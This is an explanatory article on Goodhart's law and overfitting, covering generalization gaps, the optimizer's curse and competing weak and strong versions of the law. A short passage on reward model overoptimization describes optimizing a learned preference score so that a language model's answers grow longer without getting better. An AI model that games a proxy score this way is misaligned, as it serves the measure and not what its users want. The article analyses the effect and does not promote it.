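# Goodhart's Law and Overfitting in Machine Learning: The Weak and Strong Versions

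## What are Goodhart's law and overfitting?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist and longtime adviser at the Bank of England, who made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975. In statistics and machine learning, a model overfits when it does better on its training data than on new data of the same kind, because it has fitted accidents of the training data along with patterns that hold more widely. In both cases, someone cares about a quantity they cannot optimize directly, so they optimize a proxy.

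### Goodhart's remark and its later wording

In the early 1970s central banks began to adopt monetary targets. They wanted low inflation but could not set it directly, so they tried to control a monetary aggregate (a total such as cash plus certain bank deposits). Each country chose the aggregate whose past relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation, had looked steadiest. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada supposedly remarked that the central bankers had not left the targets; "rather they left us." In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, Goodhart writes that the oil shock and a property boom and bust could have disturbed any link between money and incomes, but he was struck that in most countries the link failed most badly for the aggregate that had become the target.

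Britain's monetary authorities changed their approach in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, called the experience of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy". At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he summed up the lesson by saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a joke, based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis. Decades later he told an interviewer, in Radix UK's *Big data*, that the line had made him better known than perhaps hundreds of serious articles had.

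Goodhart's explanation for why a regularity collapses is that people respond to control. Once the authorities control something, those under control have a reason to change what they do, which is also the core of the economist Robert Lucas's critique of policy models from the same years. In the monetary case, *Pears Cyclopaedia*, a reference book quoted by McIntyre (2000), points out that financial institutions can "easily devise new types of financial assets". If a central bank restrains one kind of deposit, banks can offer something that does the same job under another name, and the restrained total no longer tracks spending. Goodhart adds that the authorities respond too. Once they have announced a target, they want to be seen to hit it and may overlook some manipulation to do so.

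Most people now know Goodhart's law in a later reformulation: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who usually gets the credit, published that sentence in 1997 in an article on audit in British universities. A year earlier, Keith Hoskin had written in a chapter on the history of accountability that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Hoskin with the reformulation and Strathern with popularizing it.

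Strathern's sentence makes a different claim from Goodhart's. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities, which need not involve measurement. Suppose that sales of wedding rings have tracked births for decades, and a government that wants fewer births restricts the sale of rings. Couples marry without rings and have children as before. The statistical regularity has collapsed under control, though nobody had used ring sales as a measure of anything. Strathern's sentence is about a number that stands in for something people care about and becomes less informative. In her example of examinations, the more a good result becomes an expectation, the less useful it is for distinguishing one student from another. This can happen gradually, and her sentence doesn't specify the cause.

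Neither wording includes the claim that the thing people care about gets worse. If every pupil in a school learns to pass the test, the test is no longer a good measure in Strathern's sense, even if every pupil learns at least as much as before.

Goodhart has kept the 1975 wording. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) applies it to prediction models that people can game, such as credit scores. A statistician fits a model to unmanipulated records of past cases and publishes it. Later applicants then alter their own data to raise their scores, which takes money or effort, and they have most reason to alter the items that carry most weight in the model. If the statistician keeps using the old formula, its predictions come out too high. Images in a training set do not change in response to a classifier, so whether overfitting falls under the same law needs a separate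 argument.

### Training, validation and test data

Suppose a program sorts photographs into ten kinds of object, such as cats, frogs and trucks. The program is a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Given an image, it computes a probability for each label and chooses the label with the highest. Its developers have a training set of 1,000 images that people have already labeled.

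To adjust the parameters, the developers need a measure of how wrong the classifier is, called the loss. A common loss for a single image is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. For a picture of a cat, the loss is about 0.11 if the classifier gave "cat" a probability of 0.9, about 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The training program averages the loss over the labeled images, calculates which small change to the parameters would lower that average, makes that change, and repeats the process, often many thousands of times.

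The developers want accuracy, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly. They train it to lower the loss instead because most small changes to the parameters leave accuracy unchanged, so accuracy would give the training program no direction to move in. For example, raising the probability of "cat" from 0.55 to 0.56 for a picture of a cat lowers the loss a little but doesn't change the classifier's answer, and so doesn't change its accuracy.

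Developers want the classifier to be accurate on images it has not yet seen, not just on the 1,000 training images, whose labels they already have. Statisticians call the whole supply of images the population, and treat the training set as a random sample from it. Nobody can measure accuracy on the population exactly, since that would take every image. But developers can estimate it with a test set, which consists of other labeled images from the same population that are not used in training. After training, they count how many of these the classifier labels correctly. If the true accuracy is 80% and the test set holds 1,000 images, the standard error of the test score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so the score will usually be within two or three points of the true accuracy.

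Developers normally use a third collection, the validation set, to make decisions that the training loop doesn't, such as how large the network should be, how big each adjustment should be, and when to stop. They try several options and compare the results on the validation images. The winner's validation score tends to overstate its performance slightly, because the developers picked it for its high score, which may be partly due to luck. This is why they need a separate test set, which they should use only after they have made all their choices.

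In a November 2022 post on *Jascha's blog*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein described his own work in these terms. He wants to show that a new image classifier does well on a standard test set. Training on the test images would be cheating, so he uses a proxy dataset. He also cannot target accuracy directly, so he trains the classifier to minimize a loss, which is a proxy objective. His training therefore differs from his goal in both data and objective. It helps to distinguish the two differences, because more images would bring the training set closer to the population but would not reduce the mismatch between loss and accuracy.

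### Proxy, goal and discrepancy

A small piece of notation covers all of these cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write G for the goal, M for the measure that people optimize in its place (the proxy), and ξ, the Greek letter xi, for the discrepancy between them:

M = G + ξ

For a model with parameters ω, and with L(x, ω) for its loss on an image x, their version of supervised learning looks like this when the training set holds 1,000 images:

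M(ω) = −(1/1,000) × the sum of L(x, ω) over the training images

G(ω) = the expected value of −L(x, ω) for an image x drawn from the population

The minus signs turn a loss, which should be low, into a score that should be high. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the loss on both lines, so ξ here comes only from the difference between sample and population. If G is accuracy on unseen images, as it is for the developers above, ξ also includes any mismatch between low loss and correct answers. If both sides are measured in accuracy, a classifier that labels 97% of its training images correctly and 80% of new ones has a discrepancy of 17 percentage points. This difference between performance on the training data and on new data from the same source is called the generalization gap.

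The equation M = G + ξ defines ξ as the difference between M and G, so it holds without any assumptions. We make assumptions only when we describe how ξ behaves, such as how often it takes extreme values or whether it is independent of G. If the classifier's parameters are fixed before anyone looks at the data, M will be above G on some samples of training images and below it on others, but will equal G on average. This is no longer true after training, because training picks the parameters to suit these particular 1,000 images.

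Suppose that most of the frogs in the training set happen to sit on wooden tables. A classifier that treats wood grain as a sign of a frog will lower its training loss but not its loss on the population, where most frogs are elsewhere. Or suppose one of the dogs is mislabeled "cat". The classifier can lower its loss on that image only by treating that dog, and perhaps a few others that look like it, as a cat. At the extreme, a program could store all 1,000 images with their labels and look up the answer. It would score 100% on the training set and about 10% on new images, the same as guessing among ten equally common labels.

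The word overfitting is used in different ways, and the difference matters for the comparison with Goodhart's law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang define it in a footnote as fitting the training data so far that it becomes "counterproductive", with the result that the model cannot repeat its performance on other data. This definition combines harm from the extra fitting with a gap between performance on training data and on new data, but the gap can grow without the harm. Suppose further training raises a classifier's accuracy from 85% to 95% on the training images and from 78% to 80% on new ones. The gap has grown from 7 points to 15, so the classifier is overfitting more, but it is also a better classifier. Overfitting in the plain sense is the gap, whether or not G also falls.

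The notation also applies outside machine learning. El-Mhamdi and Hoang let ω stand for anything one might choose among, including research papers and strategic plans. In one of their examples, G is how good a scientist someone is, which nobody knows how to write down, and M might be a count of that person's citations. Here ξ is everything that attracts citations without being good science. It doesn't come from having a small sample, so counting more citations would not remove it.

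### Optimization pressure and the shape of the curve

A proxy does little damage if nobody optimizes for it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy. This is usually called optimization pressure, and some statements of the law now include the term. For example, the EA Forum's *Goodhart's Law* says that a proxy stops being a good proxy when it becomes the target of optimization pressure.

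The measure of pressure depends on the method. It is the number of steps when training a single classifier, and the number of candidates when a developer trains many classifiers and keeps the best. Theorists often prefer a description that doesn't depend on the method, in which they rank a large collection of candidates by M and keep only the top fraction α. Keeping the top half is mild pressure, and keeping the top thousandth is severe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study G among the remaining candidates as α shrinks toward zero. Equivalently, Majka and El-Mhamdi keep only cases in which M exceeds a threshold m, and let m rise. Either way, a candidate can pass because its G is high or because its ξ is high, and selecting on M does not distinguish the two.

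On a graph with optimization pressure along the horizontal axis, M and G both rise at first. The classifier starts at about 10% accuracy, and in the early steps it learns features that are common to cats and trucks in general, so lowering its loss on the training images also helps it classify new ones. Later, M keeps rising because the training loop keeps pushing it up, while G flattens out. According to Sohl-Dickstein, optimization has by then used up the "useable similarity between proxy and goal", so further gains on the training set come increasingly from fitting the wooden tables and wrong labels.

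After that, G can plateau, decline, or end below where it started. Suppose accuracy on new images has reached 80%. In a plateau, it stays there however long training continues. In a decline, it may slip to 74%, and the developers would have done better to stop earlier, though they still have a far better classifier than the one they began with. In the third case, net harm, accuracy ends below its initial 10%, so it would have been better not to train at all. Saying that training causes net harm is a much stronger claim than saying that it leads to a decline.

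Few people doubt that a reasonable proxy helps at first, or that the help runs out. The dispute is over whether the goal levels off or falls in this last part of the curve, and how far and how often it falls. The "strong version" of Goodhart's law, which Sohl-Dickstein proposed in his post, is the claim that it falls. He considers the fall extremely general in machine learning, though he grants that a very big model can often overfit its training data without getting worse on the test data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the result depends on the assumptions about the discrepancy ξ. In their easiest case, G is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ξ is independent of G and follows an exponential distribution. The expected goal then rises and levels off as M increases. When they give ξ more extreme values than that, pushing M further can lower G.

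## In what sense is overfitting a case of Goodhart's law?

Overfitting is a case of Goodhart's law if the score on the training data counts as the measure and performance on new data counts as the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write that overfitting "can be regarded as an instance of Goodhart's law", where the goal G is a model's expected performance on the population and the measure M is its average performance on the sample. Developers who choose a model for its high M tend to pick one with a high discrepancy ξ.

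A measure can stop being good only if it was good before. El-Mhamdi and Hoang therefore start with the correlation between M and G across a large collection of models, before anyone selects models for their scores. If the discrepancy ξ is independent of G, this correlation is 1/√(1 + r²), where r is the standard deviation of ξ divided by that of G. When ξ has half the standard deviation of G, the correlation is about 0.89 and M is a decent guide to G. When ξ has twice the standard deviation of G, the correlation falls to about 0.45. Goodhart's law concerns what happens to the relationship between M and G once somebody keeps only the models with the highest M.

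### Replacing accuracy with loss, and new images with old ones

Between the accuracy that Sohl-Dickstein wants and the training loss that his program lowers (machine-learning researchers call this kind of loss cross-entropy) lies a third quantity, the loss on new images:

accuracy on new images → loss on new images → loss on training images

Of two classifiers, the one with lower loss can be less accurate, even on new images. Suppose classifier A gives the correct label a probability of 0.55 on every image. It is always right, and its average loss is about 0.60. Classifier B gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on nine images out of ten, but on the tenth it gives the correct label 0.4 and a wrong one 0.6. B is right only 90% of the time, yet its average loss is about 0.14. A developer who selects for low loss will choose B, even with a million more images.

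Loss and accuracy don't conflict when the classifier's probabilities match the true ones, because those probabilities give both the lowest loss over the whole population and the highest possible accuracy. Real classifiers fall short of this, so the loss remains a proxy for accuracy, though usually a good one. Overfitting comes from the other replacement, which uses training images in place of new ones.

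### A thousand coin flippers

Selection can produce a large gap between M and G even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose a task has two equally common labels, and 1,000 classifiers answer by flipping a coin. We score them all on the same 100 labeled examples and keep the best. Each has an expected score of 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 66%. On new examples it will be right half the time, like all the others.

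G is 50% for every candidate, so the winner's extra 16 points are all discrepancy. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) treats this situation, in which all the models are equally good, as a null hypothesis that isolates the bias due to selection. Trying more candidates widens the gap slowly. The best of ten coin flippers scores about 58%, and the best of a million about 74%. Using more examples narrows the gap faster. With 10,000 examples instead of 100, the standard deviation falls to half a point, and the best of 1,000 scores about 51.6%.

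Real candidates differ in quality, so the one with the highest score is usually both better and luckier than average. Suppose the true accuracies of 1,000 classifiers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 5 points, and that sampling adds an independent error with the same standard deviation to each score. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 7.1 points, and the winner scores about 83%. Because quality and luck contribute equally to the spread of scores, on average half of the winner's 23-point lead over the mean is real. Its expected true accuracy is therefore about 71.5%, which is well above the mean but more than 11 points below its score.

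### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers someone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning it is neither too high nor too low on average. The person should still expect disappointment, because the option with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. In the paper's simplest example, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019), three options have the same true value and the estimates have independent normal errors. The expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates, and it rises to 1.54 with ten options.

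The proof takes one line. Let "chosen" be the option with the highest estimate M, and "best" the option with the highest true value G. Then:

M(chosen) − G(chosen) ≥ M(chosen) − G(best) ≥ M(best) − G(best)

The left-hand inequality holds because no option has a higher G than the best one, and the right-hand one holds because no option has a higher M than the chosen one. Which option is best doesn't depend on the estimates, so the last difference averages zero. The chosen option's discrepancy must therefore average zero or more. This argument doesn't require the errors to be normal, or even independent.

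The size of the disappointment depends on how far apart the options' true values are. It is largest when they are equal, since then even perfect estimates could not separate the options. Smith and Winkler (2007), a correction to their original paper, gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When neighboring options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the person picks the truly best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the expected disappointment is 0.07, and the person picks the best option 98% of the time. A mistake in the original simulation had made the disappointment shrink much too fast as the spacing grew, to 0.22 at one standard deviation.

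Shared errors also reduce the disappointment. Suppose two equally good options have estimates that are each as likely to be too high as too low, by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always agree, the two estimates are equal and are too high only half the time, so there is no disappointment on average. Classifiers with similar designs tend to get the same images wrong, so picking the best of 1,000 real classifiers should usually inflate the score less than picking the best of 1,000 coin flippers.

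The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate and does not mean that the person decided badly. Choosing the option with the highest estimate may still be right. Sohl-Dickstein likewise says that the curse helps explain why M and G diverge, but not why G would get worse in absolute terms.

### How much can selection cost?

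If the discrepancy has a known limit, so does the harm. Suppose that M is within ε of G for every candidate. Then the shortfall of the chosen candidate, compared with the best one available, splits into three parts:

G(best) − G(chosen) = [G(best) − M(best)] + [M(best) − M(chosen)] + [M(chosen) − G(chosen)]

The outer brackets are each at most ε. The middle one is zero or negative because the chosen candidate has the highest M. So the chosen candidate is at most 2ε worse than the best. If the untrained starting model is among the candidates, the chosen candidate is also at most 2ε worse than the starting model, so net harm is at most 2ε.

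To find ε for a sample, statisticians can use Hoeffding's inequality. For a single classifier, fixed before anyone looks at the data, and n independent examples, it states that the probability of a gap larger than ε between measured and true accuracy is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). With K candidates, the chance that any of them has such a gap is at most K times as large. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for ε gives:

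ε = √(ln(2K / 0.05) / 2n)

For 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, ε is about 0.023. With 95% confidence, the classifier with the best score has a true accuracy within 4.6 percentage points of the best of the 1,000. Raising the number of candidates to a million increases ε only to about 0.030, because K appears inside a logarithm. The sample size matters much more. With 100 examples, as in the coin-flip case, ε is 0.23, and a guarantee of being within 46 points of the best is nearly useless.

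This is reassuring about choosing among finished classifiers on validation images that none of them trained on. It is much less informative about training itself, where the candidates are all possible parameter settings. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 32 million settings. With 10,000 images, the formula then gives an ε of about 33, which is useless because two accuracies can't differ by more than 1. Counting candidates therefore cannot rule out that training does harm, though it doesn't prove harm either.

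The guarantee also requires a score with fixed limits. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, but the loss on one image can grow without limit as the probability assigned to the correct label approaches zero. When the discrepancy has no upper limit, the harm depends on how often it takes extreme values. The developers must also choose the candidate classifiers before seeing the validation scores. If they use those scores to design the next classifier, the formula no longer applies as it stands, so repeated use of a test set needs separate treatment.

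### What more data cannot fix

The coin-flip example has a feature that many cases of Goodhart's law lack, which is that a larger sample cures it. Write M∞ for the value that M would approach if the developers had unlimited data from the same source, labeled in the same way. The discrepancy then has two parts:

ξ = (M − M∞) + (M∞ − G)

For a classifier fixed in advance, the typical size of M − M∞ falls in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many images halves it. M∞ − G does not depend on the sample size.

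Suppose the developers want pickups to count as trucks, but the people who label the photographs count them as cars, and pickups make up 3% of the images. A classifier that learns to reproduce the labels perfectly will score 100% on the training set and 100% on a test set labeled by the same people, but its accuracy by the developers' definition will be 97%. The classifier has not overfit, since its training and test scores agree. Training it on more images labeled the same way will only make it more reliable at calling pickups cars.

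A standard result in statistical learning theory locates overfitting more exactly. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use it to argue that a trained model almost never achieves the best possible value of its objective. Let L be the loss on the population, and compare the trained model with an ideal one that has the lowest L of any conceivable function. The excess loss is the sum of three errors:

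- **Approximation error:** L(best in class) − L(ideal), where "best in class" is the best model that the chosen type of network can represent. A bigger network can reduce this error.
- **Estimation error:** L(best on sample) − L(best in class), where "best on sample" is the network with the lowest training loss. This error exists because the training set is only a sample, and more data tends to reduce it.
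- **Optimization error:** L(trained) − L(best on sample). This error arises because the training program stops before it reaches the lowest training loss, for lack of computing power or because the developers stopped it on purpose.

Maier and colleagues describe all three errors as zero or positive. This is true of approximation and estimation error, but optimization error, as they define it, can be negative. The network with the lowest training loss need not have the lowest population loss, so stopping training short of it can produce a better model. Suppose the ideal function has a population loss of 0.10, the best network in the class 0.25, the network that fits the sample best 0.60, and the trained network 0.45. The approximation error is then 0.15, the estimation error 0.35 and the optimization error −0.15, for a total excess of 0.35. If the developers now train all the way to the lowest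 training loss, the optimization error rises to zero and the excess rises to 0.50. Overfitting that makes a model worse appears in the equation as this kind of rise in optimization error. The claim that a trained model falls short of the ideal still holds, since no function can have a lower population loss than the ideal one.

This sum doesn't include the mislabeled pickups, because L already counts a pickup labeled "truck" as a mistake. Maier and colleagues treat this kind of problem separately, as misspecification, meaning that the objective differs from what the developer intends. A model with no approximation, estimation or optimization error would still have this problem.

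More data from the same source won't correct some failures that look like overfitting. Maier and colleagues give the example of a vision model that recognizes insects partly by the leaves behind them and fails when an insect appears against an unusual background. If the leaves are an accident of a small training set, more photographs will correct the mistake. But if photographers nearly always find insects on leaves, more photographs from the same source will show the same association. The model will then do well on a test set from that source and fail only when someone uses it elsewhere.

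### Where overfitting fits among the kinds of Goodhart effect

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In the regressional kind, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable whenever a measure is inexact. Picking the best of many classifiers on a validation set is a clear instance, and the coin flippers are the limiting case, where only noise is left. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) equate regressional Goodhart with the optimizer's curse in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on. Their example is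 a basketball team drafted on height alone. The players will probably be better than average, but not as good as their height would suggest.

Demski and Garrabrant also point out that a Bayesian estimate, which pulls each score toward what is typical, removes the predictable disappointment. In the example with true accuracies around 60%, it would turn the winner's 83% into 71.5%. The same classifier would still win, because every score moves in by the same proportion. Knowing more about the noise sometimes improves the choice, however. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the measurement adds or subtracts exactly 10 at random. A reading of 9.3 then almost certainly means a true value of −0.7, since the alternative is 19.3, and a reading of −8 almost certainly means a true value of 2. Someone who works backward from the noise in this way can nearly always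 find the best option, but would learn little about the true value by just taking the highest reading.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for the proxy leads to unusual cases in which the old relationship no longer holds. For example, an instrument may measure wind speed correctly in ordinary weather but read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits. Manheim and Garrabrant place machine learning's problem of "out of sample prediction" in this category, but they attribute it to underfitting, where a model is too simple. If someone fits a straight line or a low-degree curve to a relationship that looks simple in the observed range, optimizing the fitted formula leads outside that range, where the omitted terms are large.

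Overfitting by a trained network can also involve extremal Goodhart. Among ordinary classifiers that have learned a few broad features, a higher training score is good evidence of a higher score on new images. A program that merely memorizes its training set gets a perfect training score but is very unlike these classifiers. Modest optimization would be unlikely to produce such a program, but a search that considers only the training score would not rule it out. Demski and Garrabrant compare regressional Goodhart to predicting within the range of one's observations, and extremal Goodhart to predicting beyond it. They consider the extremal kind harder to anticipate, because mild optimization may give no sign of it.

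The causal kind requires an intervention that changes or bypasses the link between proxy and goal. A teacher who coaches pupils in exam technique raises their scores on two tests that used to reflect similar abilities, and scores on one test then predict scores on the other less well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give an example from language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, so a network that learns to predict people's preferences may give longer answers higher scores. Selecting for its score then yields longer answers that are no better. They regard causal Goodhart as a generalization of the regressional kind, and would expect the two to look similar in their experiments.

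Ordinary training on a fixed set of images is closer to selection than to intervention. It changes which parameters the developers end up with, but not the values of M and G for any given parameters. This also distinguishes it from adversarial Goodhart, in which other agents respond to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Unlike a fixed set of images, a recommendation system's training data changes in response to the system, because users react to its suggestions and it then learns from their behavior.

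### Are they the same thing?

People who discuss AI alignment online have disagreed about whether overfitting and Goodhart's law are "the same thing". Those who think so point out that in both cases, trying less hard to satisfy an inaccurate model can give a better result. Their opponents reply that Goodhart's law is broader, because its standard examples include adversaries who set out to break a proxy, and overfitting involves no such adversaries. An intermediate view is that overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is a score on a finite sample.

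Overfitting and Goodhart's law are not identical, even when no adversaries are involved. The pickup classifier satisfies its measure perfectly but misses the goal, and its training and test scores are equal, so it has a bad proxy without any overfitting. Conversely, a measure can remain useful despite a generalization gap. If every candidate scores exactly 7 points higher on the training set than on new images, the training scores are too high but still rank the candidates perfectly, and a developer who picks the highest score gets the best classifier. Choosing by training score becomes a problem when the gap differs between candidates, so that some win because they have larger gaps.

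The view that overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law holds up better, but it depends on how both terms are defined. *What is overfitting* (2021) distinguishes two definitions of overfitting. One is based on the difference between training error and test error, while the other says that a model overfits if a simpler model would generalize better. The second implies that the developers could have done better, which a gap between the two errors does not imply by itself. The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional kind of Goodhart's law does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that any definition wide enough to include it is very broad. Overfitting therefore counts as a case of the law under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, which requires only that optimization break the link between proxy and goal, but it does not involve people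 responding to control, which is the mechanism Goodhart had in mind in 1975.

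## What do the weak and strong versions of the law claim?

"Strong" Goodhart's law has at least three conflicting definitions, so the same curve can be strong under one and weak under another. Sohl-Dickstein asks whether the goal gets worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang ask whether M and G are still correlated among the highest-scoring candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi ask mainly where the average goal ends up as selection becomes extreme.

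### Worse than the peak, or worse than nothing

Sohl-Dickstein interprets the ordinary law to mean that if people keep optimizing a proxy, the goal eventually stops improving. In his strong version, once a measure has become a target and someone optimizes it effectively, "the thing it is designed to measure will grow worse."

A few lines later, he says the goal will grow "much worse than if you had done nothing at all", which is a different claim. A classifier whose accuracy slips from 80% to 74% has grown worse but is still far better than an untrained one. In a footnote on how general the effect is, he returns to the milder claim that the goal improves for a while and then gets worse, but evidence for that doesn't establish the harsher claim.

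Sohl-Dickstein also writes that the goal often diverges toward infinity. Accuracy can't do that, so the goal here must be a loss. Whether training did net harm can depend on which of the two is measured. Suppose an untrained classifier gives each of ten labels a probability of 0.1. Its accuracy is 10% and its average loss is about 2.30. After long training, it labels about 80% of new images correctly, with such high confidence that they add almost nothing to the loss. It is just as confident in a wrong label on the other 20%, where it gives the correct label a probability of one in a million, for a loss of 13.8 each. Accuracy is now eight times as high, but the average loss has risen to about 2.76. Training has greatly helped developers who need only the label, but those who need trustworthy probabilities would have been better off with the untrained network.

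### Why not "overfitting" or "Goodhart's curse"?

Sohl-Dickstein proposed a new name because he thought the existing ones described something else. Overfitting, he notes, refers to the proxy becoming better than the goal, not to the goal getting worse in absolute terms. The closest term he found was Goodhart's curse, coined by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the forum LessWrong, explains that a powerful agent optimizing a proxy for human values will tend to find the places where the proxy is too high. Sohl-Dickstein rejects the term because its definition names the optimizer's curse as the cause, and he thinks the curse only widens the gap between the proxy and the goal.

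One example in *Goodhart's Curse* supports Sohl-Dickstein's footnote. If M and G are positively correlated and follow a joint normal distribution, taking the highest M is still the best strategy and will probably yield a very high G. Another example there counts against the footnote. Five actions are each worth $10, and estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are each worth −$20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. One of the bad actions will have the highest estimate about 90% of the time, so choosing by estimate yields about −$17 on average, compared with −$5 for choosing at random. The footnote is therefore too sweeping, because the optimizer's curse can lower the goal in absolute terms if the worst options are also the hardest to measure.

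### Correlation among the top candidates

El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate the correlation between M and G within the top fraction α of candidates as α shrinks. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation is near zero and strong if it is negative. In a third category, infinite Goodhart, the expected G among these candidates falls toward minus infinity. This can't happen if the goal has a lowest possible value, as accuracy does.

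They also describe the weak law as over-optimization being useless for the goal, and the strong law as its being harmful. These descriptions don't always match the correlations. Suppose that G and ξ are independent and normal, that G has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that ξ has half that standard deviation:

| Candidates kept | Average G | Correlation of M and G among them |
|---|---|---|
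| All | 0 | 0.89 |
| Top half | 0.7 | 0.77 |
| Top thousandth | 3.0 | 0.46 |
| Top millionth | 4.4 | 0.35 |

The correlation fades because the survivors have similar values of M, while the luck in their scores varies almost as much as before. This makes M a poor guide to which survivor is best. But tightening the cutoff still raises the survivors' average goal value, so further selection is still useful.

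A negative correlation doesn't guarantee that stricter selection will do harm either. Suppose three survivors have M scores of 1, 2 and 3 and G values of 5, 10 and 1. The correlation is about −0.44, yet dropping the survivor with the lowest M raises the average G from 5.3 to 5.5. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of a loss. If G falls from 80.2 to 80.1 to 80.0 as M rises in equal steps, the correlation is −1, even though G has fallen by only 0.2.

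### The average goal in the limit

Majka and El-Mhamdi define four outcomes as the threshold for M rises toward the highest possible value:

- No Goodhart: M and G stay positively correlated, and the average goal approaches its highest possible value.
- Benign: the correlation goes to zero, but the average goal still approaches its highest possible value.
- Weak: beyond some threshold, the average goal stays below a level that is itself below the highest possible value.
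- Strong: the average goal approaches its lowest possible value.

The weak category is broad. If G lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5 before selection, a final average of 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 would be weak, although the first is a large gain and the last is a large loss. Only an average that approaches 0 is strong. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong version in which the discrepancy tends to be large when the goal is small. The average goal starts at 1 and approaches 0 as the threshold rises.

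Their text does not quite match these formal definitions. They describe the strong law as a decreasing average goal and equate it with El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong law. A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 is strong under that description but weak under the formal definition. They follow the formal definition when they classify earlier results. They label as weak the cases where ξ is independent of G and extreme values are common for ξ but rare for G, including one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang had called strong.

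The weak category is also close to a tautology. The forum post *The reverse Goodhart problem* separates two claims that people often conflate. The first is that maximizing a proxy raises the goal less than maximizing the goal itself would. This is nearly trivial, because maximizing the proxy can at best do equally well. The second is that the goal rises more slowly under strong optimization and eventually falls, which need not happen.

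To show this, the post pairs any goal G that suffers from the problem with a mirror-image goal, G′ = 2M − G, where M is the proxy. Suppose M goes from 0 to 10 to 20 while G goes from 0 to 9 to 5. Then G′ goes from 0 to 11 to 35. Optimizing M eventually lowers G but raises G′ faster and faster. A commenter objects that G′ is correlated with M by construction, whereas people usually choose a proxy knowing only that it has tracked their goal so far. This is a good reason to expect few goals like G′ in practice. But the example still proves that using a proxy isn't enough to make the goal fall. A fall also requires some further fact about the goal and how it relates to the proxy.

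### The same curves under different labels

Two curves from El-Mhamdi and Hoang's paper illustrate the disagreement. In the first, G lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5. Mild selection raises the average, but severe selection returns it to 0.5 because the extreme values of ξ outweigh G. The second curve comes from the normal case above, where the average goal keeps rising indefinitely while the correlation weakens.

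| What happens to the average goal | Sohl-Dickstein | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rises, then falls back to where it started | Strong if "worse" means worse than the peak; not strong if it means worse than doing nothing | Strong | Weak |
| It rises forever while the correlation fades | Not even the ordinary law holds | Weak | Benign |

In the first case, the correlation turns negative and then rises back toward zero, so El-Mhamdi and Hoang's label depends on the path as well as the limit. The second case fits Strathern's sentence because M gets worse at telling the remaining candidates apart. It doesn't fit Sohl-Dickstein's version of the ordinary law, because the goal never stops improving. The definitions agree when the goal levels off below its maximum while the correlation drops to zero, which is the ordinary law for Sohl-Dickstein and the weak law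 in both papers.

Later writers have mixed the definitions. Maier and colleagues require both a negative correlation and a falling average goal for the strong law. They call cases "benign" when extreme values are more common for G than for ξ. Majka and El-Mhamdi list these cases under no Goodhart if ξ rarely takes extreme values. Maier and colleagues argue that the strong law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems under continued optimization. On their definition, the goal would fall from its peak but would not necessarily end below its starting point.

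### Choosing a baseline

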